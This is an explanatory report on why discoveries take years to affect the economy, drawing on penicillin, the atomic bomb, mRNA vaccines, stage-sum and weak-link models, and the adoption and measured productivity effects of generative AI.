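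### What the comparison with computers shows

David's 1990 comparison, published when economists were puzzling over the Solow paradox, suggested that it was too early to judge computers by the productivity statistics. David and Wright later reported that computers and other office machinery supplied only about 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. They considered the use of computers in the late 1980s roughly comparable to the electrification of factories around 1900, two decades before the surge in productivity.

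Productivity growth revived after 1995, within a few years of David's article, but that doesn't confirm his explanation, because falling computer prices may account for the revival instead. The comparison shows that a technology can have little visible effect on national productivity for decades and still have a large effect later. Weak productivity figures in the early years are therefore poor evidence that a technology will fail.

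A slow start is equally poor evidence that a technology will succeed. Economists study the dynamo because it transformed industry, and a technology that never did so could have started just as slowly. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) wrote that changes on this scale typically take decades, but that nothing guarantees a gain at the end, because firms may invest heavily in approaches they later abandon. David and Wright also warned that a similar pace of adoption in two periods may be a coincidence, and that the path of computers would depend on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made.

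The 40-year delay in America is not a standard one, because much of that time went on building a power network and waiting for old factories to become unprofitable. Japan's small workshops had fewer old machines to hold them back. A technology that runs on equipment firms already own could spread without those delays, though firms might still need time to reorganise their work around it.

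## Penicillin, nuclear fission and mRNA vaccines as compressed lags

In wars and pandemics, governments have set deadlines for developing new technologies and paid heavily to meet them. The best-known results are mass-produced penicillin, the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA). Each intensive effort took less than four years, but it began anywhere from three to almost 60 years after the original discovery.

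| | Original finding | Start of the intensive effort | Result | Time before the effort | Length of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1928 | Summer 1941 | Large-scale plant, March 1944 | 13 years | Under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | December 1938 | October 1941 | First test, July 1945 | Almost 3 years | Under 4 years |
| mRNA vaccine | 1961 | January 2020 | First US authorisation, December 2020 | 59 years | 11 months |

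### Penicillin

On 3 September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that no bacteria were growing around a patch of mould on one of his culture dishes. He named the active substance penicillin and published the finding in June 1929. His paper barely mentioned treating patients, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. His assistants could not purify penicillin because it was so unstable, and others who tried also failed. According to Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, interest in drugs against bacteria had faded by the early 1930s and revived only when the first sulfa drugs succeeded later in the decade.

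Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, then found Fleming's paper and suggested to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that they try to isolate penicillin. Their department already had the mould because Florey's predecessor had requested a sample from Fleming for a different purpose. They started in earnest in 1939 and by 1940 had enough penicillin to protect mice from a deadly infection. On 12 February 1941 they gave it to their first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander. He improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

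The ten years of little progress seem to have come mostly from a lack of interest. A lack of expensive equipment can't explain them, because the Oxford team grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, although it did have some newer purification methods.

Making enough penicillin for an army was much harder. British companies were busy with war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers increased the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of starch manufacture. They also looked for strains that would grow throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface. The most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market.

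Companies then had to get air into the tanks without filling them with foam, keep them cool and extract a drug that heat destroyed. They could lose two-thirds of the penicillin during purification. On 1 March 1944, Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant, in Brooklyn.

*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how the US government sped up this work. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime research agency, persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part and passed information between them. The War Production Board considered more than 175 companies, chose about 20 and gave them priority for building materials. Private firms paid almost three-quarters of the $30 million cost of the plants, but they received generous tax relief, and the government bought most of the penicillin at prices that covered the firms' costs plus a profit.

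A course of treatment took about a million units of penicillin, so the American Chemical Society's output figures give a rough number of patients:

| Year | US output (units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 billion | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | Over 6,800 billion | 6.8 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 billion | 133 million |

American pharmacies began selling penicillin on 15 March 1945, about four years after Albert Alexander was treated with it. Testing took little of that time, partly because penicillin worked so well that doctors could see its effect in a few patients. Hospitals later received free supplies in return for case reports, which covered more than 10,000 people. A million units of penicillin cost $200 in 1943 and less than $1 in 1949.

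A Dutch yeast company made penicillin without any of this support during the German occupation of the Netherlands. Gaynes reports that its scientists received a collection of moulds in January 1944 and were secretly producing penicillin by July, with help from a Swiss journal article about the Allied results. They grew the mould in milk bottles. Their success suggests that a small, determined group could make penicillin without much money, but supplying millions of patients required something like the American programme.

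### Nuclear fission

Physicists saw the importance of nuclear fission almost immediately. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Early in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. Each split released energy and neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

The American government still spent little on fission for almost three years. At least two members of the committee in charge of weapons research doubted that scarce physicists should work on uranium when other military problems were more urgent. Even after the budget tripled in 1941, it was only a few hundred thousand dollars. President Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December made it urgent.

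The main difficulty was getting enough material for a bomb. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Engineers could separate it from the rest or use a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. There were three promising ways to separate uranium-235 and two ways to make plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so OSRD funded all five.

If each method has a chance p of working, and one method's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that at least one of n methods works is

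1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of the five methods has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%. Trying them one after another gives the same chance but could take five times as long. Three of the five were still in use by mid-1943.

Engineers also designed and began building some of the full-size plants before they had finished learning from the pilot plants. The first reactor started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, but at its low power it would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The army tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

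OSRD's fission contracts came to $19 million, about 1% of the roughly $2 billion cost of the whole bomb project. Most of the rest paid for plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. The United States therefore sped up the project mainly by building factories early, including some it might not have needed.

Generating electricity from fission took much longer. In 1956, 18 years after the discovery of fission, Britain opened Calder Hall, which supplied power to the national grid and made plutonium for weapons. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, followed in 1957. Nuclear power still produced slightly more than 1% of American electricity in 1970, and it took about another 20 years to reach a fifth.

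The atomic bomb and nuclear power both depended on the discovery of fission, but the bomb had a buyer willing to pay almost any price. Power stations had to compete with coal, and American law prevented private companies from owning reactors until 1954. Governments also wanted reactors for weapons and submarines first. The difference between the two lags is good evidence that priorities affect how quickly a discovery is put to use, though some of the difference may arise because power stations have to run reliably for decades.

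### Six decades of work on mRNA

Cells use mRNA to carry a gene's instructions to the structures that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making one of a virus's proteins, from which the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Two papers in 1961 established that mRNA exists, although *Messenger RNA vaccines and beyond* traces the discovery through several laboratories from the mid-1950s.

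The next 59 years were more active than penicillin's first decade. According to *mRNA-based therapies*, researchers delivered mRNA into human cells in 1978. By 1984 they could make mRNA for a chosen protein in the laboratory, and in 1990 they injected it into mice, whose muscles produced the protein. An mRNA flu vaccine produced an immune response in mice in 1993.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) broke down easily, was hard to get into cells and caused inflammation. *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines* reports that most companies working on mRNA vaccines moved their money elsewhere in the 1990s because stable mixtures of mRNA and fatty particles cost too much to make. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and her colleagues showed that modifying mRNA's nucleosides, which are among its chemical building blocks, could prevent much of the immune reaction. *Progress and prospects of mRNA-based drugs in pre-clinical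 and clinical applications* dates the company CureVac's trial of an mRNA rabies vaccine in healthy people to 2013.

The newer companies BioNTech and Moderna spent about ten years on research without a product on the market. BioNTech lost about €180 million in 2019, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. More money in the 1990s might have produced mRNA vaccines sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner, because researchers did not yet know how to prevent the inflammation that mRNA caused.

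Karikó writes in *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025) that 60 years passed between the discovery of mRNA and the first approved product. That is nearly as long as the lag from quantum mechanics to the computer-driven rise in productivity. The famous 11-month development of the COVID-19 vaccine began with the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, when most of the technology for the vaccine already existed.

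### The vaccines of 2020

Chinese researchers published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. US regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, cite four years as the previous record for developing a vaccine. The companies could adapt a method they had already tested in people, and they knew which protein to target from earlier research on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

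The US government launched Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020. It supported six vaccines that used three technologies, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna, for instance, received nearly $1 billion for research and a deal worth up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. The deal meant Moderna already had a buyer if its vaccine succeeded.

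The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked the companies how they had saved time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes several changes:

- Companies began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running.
- Every company that had reached Phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing Phase 1.
- One company took three weeks to review its Phase 2 data and prepare for Phase 3, a step that might normally take six months.
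- At least half of the companies began human trials before completing some of the usual animal studies. They used data from similar vaccines or ran the animal studies at the same time.

The pandemic itself also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial compares how many people fall ill in the vaccinated and placebo groups, so it can't produce an answer until enough of them have caught the disease. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases are in the placebo group, and the wait is roughly

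number of cases needed ÷ (people in the placebo group × share who fall ill each month)

Suppose researchers need 150 cases and have 15,000 people in the placebo group. They will wait two months if 0.5% of that group falls ill each month, but 20 months if only 0.05% does. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill within four months of the start. The groups were about equal in size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

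More money could not speed up every step. The companies still tested their vaccines in small groups before starting large trials. The two doses had to be three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose to look for side effects. The dosing interval and follow-up together took almost three months. A normal licence requires at least six months of safety data, and Pfizer received one only in August 2021.

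Manufacturing also fell behind. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January.

### What the vaccines cost and how many deaths they prevented

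By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing COVID-19 vaccines. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) puts the total at $29.8 billion or more by September 2021, including purchases of doses. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* estimates that developing the vaccines and delivering them for a year cost $79.4 billion worldwide, including $42.7 billion for advance purchases.

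*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories between December 2020 and December 2021, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when based on excess deaths, which include those that countries failed to record as COVID-19.

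At the lower figure, the world spent about $5,500 for each death prevented. The vaccines prevented an average of 1.2 million deaths a month, so it made sense to risk paying for factories that might prove useless. The estimates are uncertain because they compare what happened with a modelled world without vaccines, where people and governments might have behaved differently. They also cover every COVID-19 vaccine, including those that Operation Warp Speed did not support.

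COVID-19 vaccines were not distributed as quickly as they were developed. COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines, aimed for 20% coverage, and the World Health Organization aimed for 40% by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues note that shortages prevented the world from meeting these targets.

### Crash programmes that failed or came too late

A second penicillin project tried to make the drug by chemical synthesis instead of from mould. OSRD's medical leaders thought this would be cheaper and easier on a large scale, and some scientists promised results within months. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part. But penicillin's structure was unexpectedly difficult to work out, and chemists did not settle it until 1945. The government closed the project once the mould-based plants had succeeded.

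Gross and Sampat add that the prospect of a synthetic drug may have slowed investment in those plants, because companies feared it would make the plants obsolete. Running projects in parallel can therefore cause some delay as well as prevent it. The research on synthesis still helped chemists develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

Malaria research had a similar result. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Their main success, chloroquine, became an important treatment after the war but came too late for soldiers in it. In 1943 researchers established that atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, was safe and effective, and the army relied on it instead.

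HIV is a clearer failure, because money and political attention have lasted for decades. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. The virus mutates quickly, and unlike with COVID-19, people almost never clear the infection on their own, so researchers have no natural recovery to imitate.

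HIV vaccine trials are also much slower. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial recorded 170 cases in four months. The most encouraging HIV trial, in Thailand, followed about 16,000 people for more than three years and recorded 125 infections. The vaccine's estimated efficacy was only 31%.

Adding teams helps less when they all face the same unsolved problem. In the earlier example, five independent methods, each with a 30% chance of success, gave an 83% chance that at least one would work. If every method instead depends on the same breakthrough, which has a 30% chance of happening, the chance of success cannot exceed 30%, even with a hundred teams.

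### How exceptional the successes were

Penicillin, nuclear fission and mRNA vaccines show that money and priority can greatly shorten the stages after scientists have a workable idea. Companies usually wait for trial results before building a factory because they don't want to pay for one they may never use. A government can remove this wait by taking on the financial risk. This counts against a simple reading of the objection from historical lags, which treats delays outside research as fixed.

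The cases are much weaker evidence that most lags could be this short. Governments chose problems for which much of the necessary knowledge already existed, and people remember the projects that worked. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, recalled that there was little time for new basic research during the war. Money also had less effect on the earlier research. It could not guarantee a synthetic penicillin or an HIV vaccine, and the history of mRNA suggests that even a promising idea may need several more discoveries.

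The War Production Board could give penicillin plants priority for materials only by making other projects wait. Some wartime methods, such as testing treatments on prisoners, would now be unacceptable. Gross and Sampat point out that OSRD had a single main customer, the military, which could say what it needed and order its members to use the result. They doubt the same approach would be enough for problems such as climate change, where millions of different users have to change what they do.

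Penicillin and the mRNA vaccines also required little change from the people who used them. A doctor could inject penicillin in an existing hospital on the day it arrived. Electric motors, by contrast, raised output most when owners redesigned their factories, and a large government order for motors would not have brought about that redesign.

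## How delays at separate stages add up

The wartime and pandemic programmes made some stages many times faster and left others, such as the follow-up period in vaccine trials, almost unchanged. AI that automated research could have a similarly uneven effect. How much sooner discoveries would then have an impact depends on how the delays at each stage combine.

### The stage-sum formula

If a discovery goes through its stages one after another, the whole lag is

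total lag = L₁/s₁ + L₂/s₂ + … + Lₙ/sₙ

where L is the present length of a stage and s is the number of times faster it becomes. The table applies this to an invented 40-year path.

| Stage | Now | Research ten times faster | Everything except adoption ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Engineering and scale-up | 12 years | 12 years | 1.2 years |
| Testing and approval | 8 years | 8 years | 0.8 years |
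| Adoption | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Total | 40 years | 31 years | 13 years |

Making research ten times faster saves nine years, and even instant research would save only ten. When everything except adoption becomes ten times faster, the lag falls to 13 years, and adoption's share of it rises from a quarter to more than three-quarters. Doubling the speed of adoption would then save five years, while doubling the speed of research would save six months. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a whole program speeds up when one part of it runs faster.

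The answer also depends on how much of each stage is research. For example, research remained the largest source of cost savings in batteries after they went on sale. If half of the 12 years of scale-up were research that AI could also do ten times faster, the lag would fall to 25.6 years instead of 31.

Stages can also overlap. If companies did all their testing during scale-up, the original path would take 32 years instead of 40, even though no stage got faster. Vaccine makers saved some time this way in 2020.

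### Delay and flow

The formula gives the lag for a single discovery, but economic growth depends on how many discoveries start producing economic benefits each year. Suppose every discovery takes exactly 20 years to do so, and scientists start making ten times as many discoveries per year in 2030. The number that start producing benefits each year stays the same until 2050 and then rises tenfold. The lag delays the faster growth by 20 years but does not reduce it.

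Shortening the lag speeds up growth only temporarily. If the lag falls steadily from 20 years to 10 over a decade, 20 years' worth of discoveries begin to benefit the economy in those ten years, twice the usual rate. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the economy stays ten years ahead of where it would have been. If it normally grows by 2% a year, that makes it about 22% larger.

A fixed lag also leaves the economy further behind science when science grows faster. If the number of discoveries made each year grows by 2% a year, a 20-year lag means today's payoffs come from a year with about two-thirds as many discoveries as this one. At 30% growth, they come from a year with about 1/190 as many.

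### Why the average lag misleads

Real lags vary greatly. Doctors used X-rays within weeks of their discovery, while photography took 56 years to go from conception to realisation. When the number of discoveries rises, those with short lags can affect the economy long before the average lag has passed.

As an illustration, suppose that 10% of discoveries pay off within five years and that scientists suddenly start making ten times as many discoveries. Call the old flow of payoffs 1. Five years later, the slower discoveries still contribute 0.9, because they date from before the increase. The quick ones used to contribute 0.1 and now contribute ten times as much, so the flow is

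0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

The flow has nearly doubled in five years, even though the average lag may be several decades. If the quick 10% take 3 years and all the others take 35, the average is about 32 years. For any mixture of lags,

flow after t years = 1 + (m − 1) × F(t)

where m is the number of times more discoveries scientists make and F(t) is the share of payoffs that arrive within t years. A forecast for the first few years therefore needs the share of short lags, and an average of 32 years gives little idea of that share.

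The 10% figure is invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. One is that the extra discoveries are worth as much as the old ones and pay off as quickly. This may be wrong if scientists already pursue their most promising ideas. If each extra discovery were worth half as much, the flow would rise to 1.45 instead of 1.9.

Even a flow 1.9 times the old one would raise growth only moderately. If discoveries accounted for all of the 0.8% annual growth in American total factor productivity from 1988 to 2022, that growth would rise to about 1.5% a year. The gain of 0.7 percentage points is smaller than the increase in American labour productivity growth after 1995.

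### When later stages can't keep up

The other assumption is that engineers, laboratories, factories and customers can handle ten times as many discoveries. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives an example of a laboratory that can't. The laboratory has ten ideas a month worth testing and can test eight of them. AI then raises the number of ideas to 100 a month, but the laboratory can test only ten, so it gets only 25% more results.

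The backlog grows by 90 ideas a month. After a year the laboratory has 1,080 untested ideas, which would take it nine years to test. In the stage-sum formula, the testing stage would keep getting longer even though each test takes the same time. Fixed testing capacity prevents most of the benefit of having more ideas until someone builds more laboratories or finds a quicker test, whereas a fixed lag would only postpone that benefit.

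The same limit would remove almost all of the gain in the illustration. If later stages could handle only 25% more of the quick discoveries, the flow after five years would be

0.9 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.025

This is an increase of 2.5% instead of 90%.

Some scientists report that such queues are already forming. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average.

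Checking AI's work uses up part of the time it saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

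The survey is better evidence that queues exist than that AI caused them. It relied on scientists' own judgements and had no comparison group working without AI. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, and a longer list would matter little if the added ideas were poor. According to Sina, more than 80% of the scientists thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years. A backlog can therefore grow while science speeds up, as it does in the laboratory example.

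A laboratory with more ideas than it can test can also choose among them, and Codreanu expects AI to help with this choice. If AI doubled the share of tests that succeed, and the laboratory ran ten tests a month instead of eight, it would have 2.5 times as many successes. How much AI helps depends on how well it can predict a result before anyone runs the experiment.

Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. A summary of that report on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), says that scientists hardly used Claude for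 the 20% of tasks that AI seemed least able to do, which included most physical work.

Anthropic's economists also estimated that AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it at most 15- or 16-fold. They present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. In the stage-sum formula, a 16-fold limit would arise if about 6% of the work could not be sped up. The limit is therefore sensitive to small amounts of such work, even in fields that need few experiments.

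### Complementary inputs and weak links

Ideas and experiments are complementary inputs. A laboratory needs both, and a shortage of one limits the value of having more of the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, producers cut their relative use of it by about σ%.

For two equally important inputs, X and Z, a standard formula for output is

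Y = [½ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

Suppose X, Z and Y all start at 1. The table shows how output changes when X increases and Z does not. It gives the formula's limit for values of σ where the formula is undefined.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when X rises tenfold | Output when X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
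| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, increasing a single input can raise output only up to a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for the 40-year path, with each input's share of costs replacing each stage's share of the lag, so if an input that accounts for 2% of costs became free and unlimited, output would rise by only about 2%.

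As an input becomes abundant, its share of the economy shrinks. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in X cuts its share of total costs from 50% to 9%, and a second tenfold rise adds only 9% to output. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Agriculture and other sectors with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of national output, while slower-improving sectors expand.

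Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Their model also allows growth to explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, because no slow human task would then limit output.

Charles Jones, one of those three economists, has since tried to estimate how strong the limit is. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the scarce tasks "weak links". The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while most other parts worked. Computing is an economic example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today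 has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti divided the American economy's work into tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. They estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If no tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, total factor productivity in the American private business sector would have grown 87% less between then and 2023. Better machines alone would have added little, because the work that people still did would have limited output.

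They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas allow more automation. In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

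The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". The simulations also depend on how soon AI automates the last tasks, which past automation may not predict well. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the critic Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario.

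Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between such forecasts to disagreement over how tightly weak links limit output. Producers have sometimes worked around weak links. Battery makers replaced much of their cobalt with other metals, and some vaccine companies used data from similar vaccines instead of animal studies. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this by including new ways to do old tasks. But it bases the pace of such improvements on past data, and AI that could do both engineering and research might find substitutes much faster.

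## AI's own path from research to economic effect

The five dates that separate the stages of other technologies also apply to AI. It took decades to go from its main scientific idea to a mass-market product, then spread among individuals within a few years. By late 2026, economists still disagreed about whether AI had raised American productivity.

### From back-propagation to ChatGPT

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn through back-propagation. This method compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error E changes with each weight w. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction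 that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The program repeats this for many examples.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used the same method to win an image-recognition competition. They used two graphics cards made for video games to train their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network's top five guesses left out the correct label for 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

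Since 1986, labelled images had become far more plentiful and computing far cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would have risen about 8,000-fold in 26 years. This fits Potter's finding that missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science did. Lack of interest also contributed to the delay, because most AI researchers preferred other methods for much of that time.

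In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can process all the words of a passage at once during training instead of one after another. This made training on huge amounts of text practical, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer.

| Stage | Event | Year | Years since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Back-propagation trains networks with several layers | 1986 | 0 |
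| Invention | Deep network wins image-recognition competition | 2012 | 26 |
| Further invention | Transformer | 2017 | 31 |
| Commercial introduction | ChatGPT | 2022 | 36 |
| Widespread adoption | More than a billion users | 2026 | 40 |
| Measured productivity gain | Not yet clear | – | Over 40 |

Other start and end dates are defensible. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the core of back-propagation in 1970, and banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. ChatGPT came 52 years after Linnainmaa's work, 36 years after the 1986 paper and 5 years after the transformer.

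By the table's dates, 36 of the first 40 years came before ChatGPT. Most of that time went to research and engineering, including making chips cheaper, so AI's history so far gives little support to the premise that most of the delay lies outside research. That could change if a productivity gain takes many more years to appear.

### Why people adopted it quickly

OpenAI passed a billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. Generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time personal computers took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports national survey results.

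ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over existing networks, whereas offices had to buy and install personal computers. OpenAI could also give every user a better model on the same day by updating the software on its servers. Businesses could start using it without rebuilding a factory. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of American executives that most firms using AI rent it from suppliers and add little capital of their own.

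AI suppliers did have to build data centres and equip them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates American spending on this at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. A few large companies paid for the equipment, so their customers didn't each have to find the money before using AI. The short lag also excludes the decades that other companies spent building the internet and mobile networks.

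WIPO's figure of a few days for generative AI measures how quickly it reached the first users in each country. A stricter test is how long it took to reach 20% of possible users. Workers passed that mark within two years of ChatGPT's release. By the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed Americans used generative AI for work in a given week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Firms took about twice as long, with 17% to 20% using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

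### How much businesses use it

Newer estimates of business use of AI range from a quarter to more than three-quarters, depending on what they count. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) both chart the answers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, using data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) includes a survey of executives that gives more weight to firms with more employees.

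| What the estimate counts | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Kent Applied | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that did so | Willison | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | Harvard University | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | St. Louis Fed | September 2026 | Over 50% |
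| Workers whose employer uses AI | Allen | November 2025 | 78% |

Executives' answers put AI use at 78% when the Census figure was 18%. Part of the gap arises because the Census survey mostly reaches small firms, which is Allen's main explanation. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers and are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the figure to 32% and closes only 14 of the 60 points. Much of the rest may come from what respondents count as using AI.

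The Census trend is also hard to interpret because the survey's wording has changed. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function instead of only the production of goods or services. Willison reports that on 19 October 2026 the bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

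Most AI use is light. More than half of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and in November 2025 only 12% of workers used generative AI every day. The share who use it for work at all has also stopped rising, at least for now: it was 40.7% in November 2025 and 40.5% in August 2026.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate how much time this use saves. They ask people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it, and count everyone else as saving nothing. The estimated savings rose from 1.4% of all American work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and Harvard's tracker gives 2.1% for August. That is 50 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers, or about two hours for each worker who uses AI.

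*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of workers reported saving at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The highest answer in the survey by Bick and colleagues is "more than 4" hours, so it can't measure the largest savings. Lazer and colleagues' figures imply that at least 96 hours a week are saved per 100 workers, or 2.4% of their time if each works 40 hours. Both estimates depend on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

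### From hours saved to productivity

If workers used all the time they saved to produce more, a 2.1% time saving would raise output per hour by about the same percentage. That averages less than 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. American productivity growth has changed by more than twice as much between decades for other reasons, so even the full gain would be hard to identify in national statistics.

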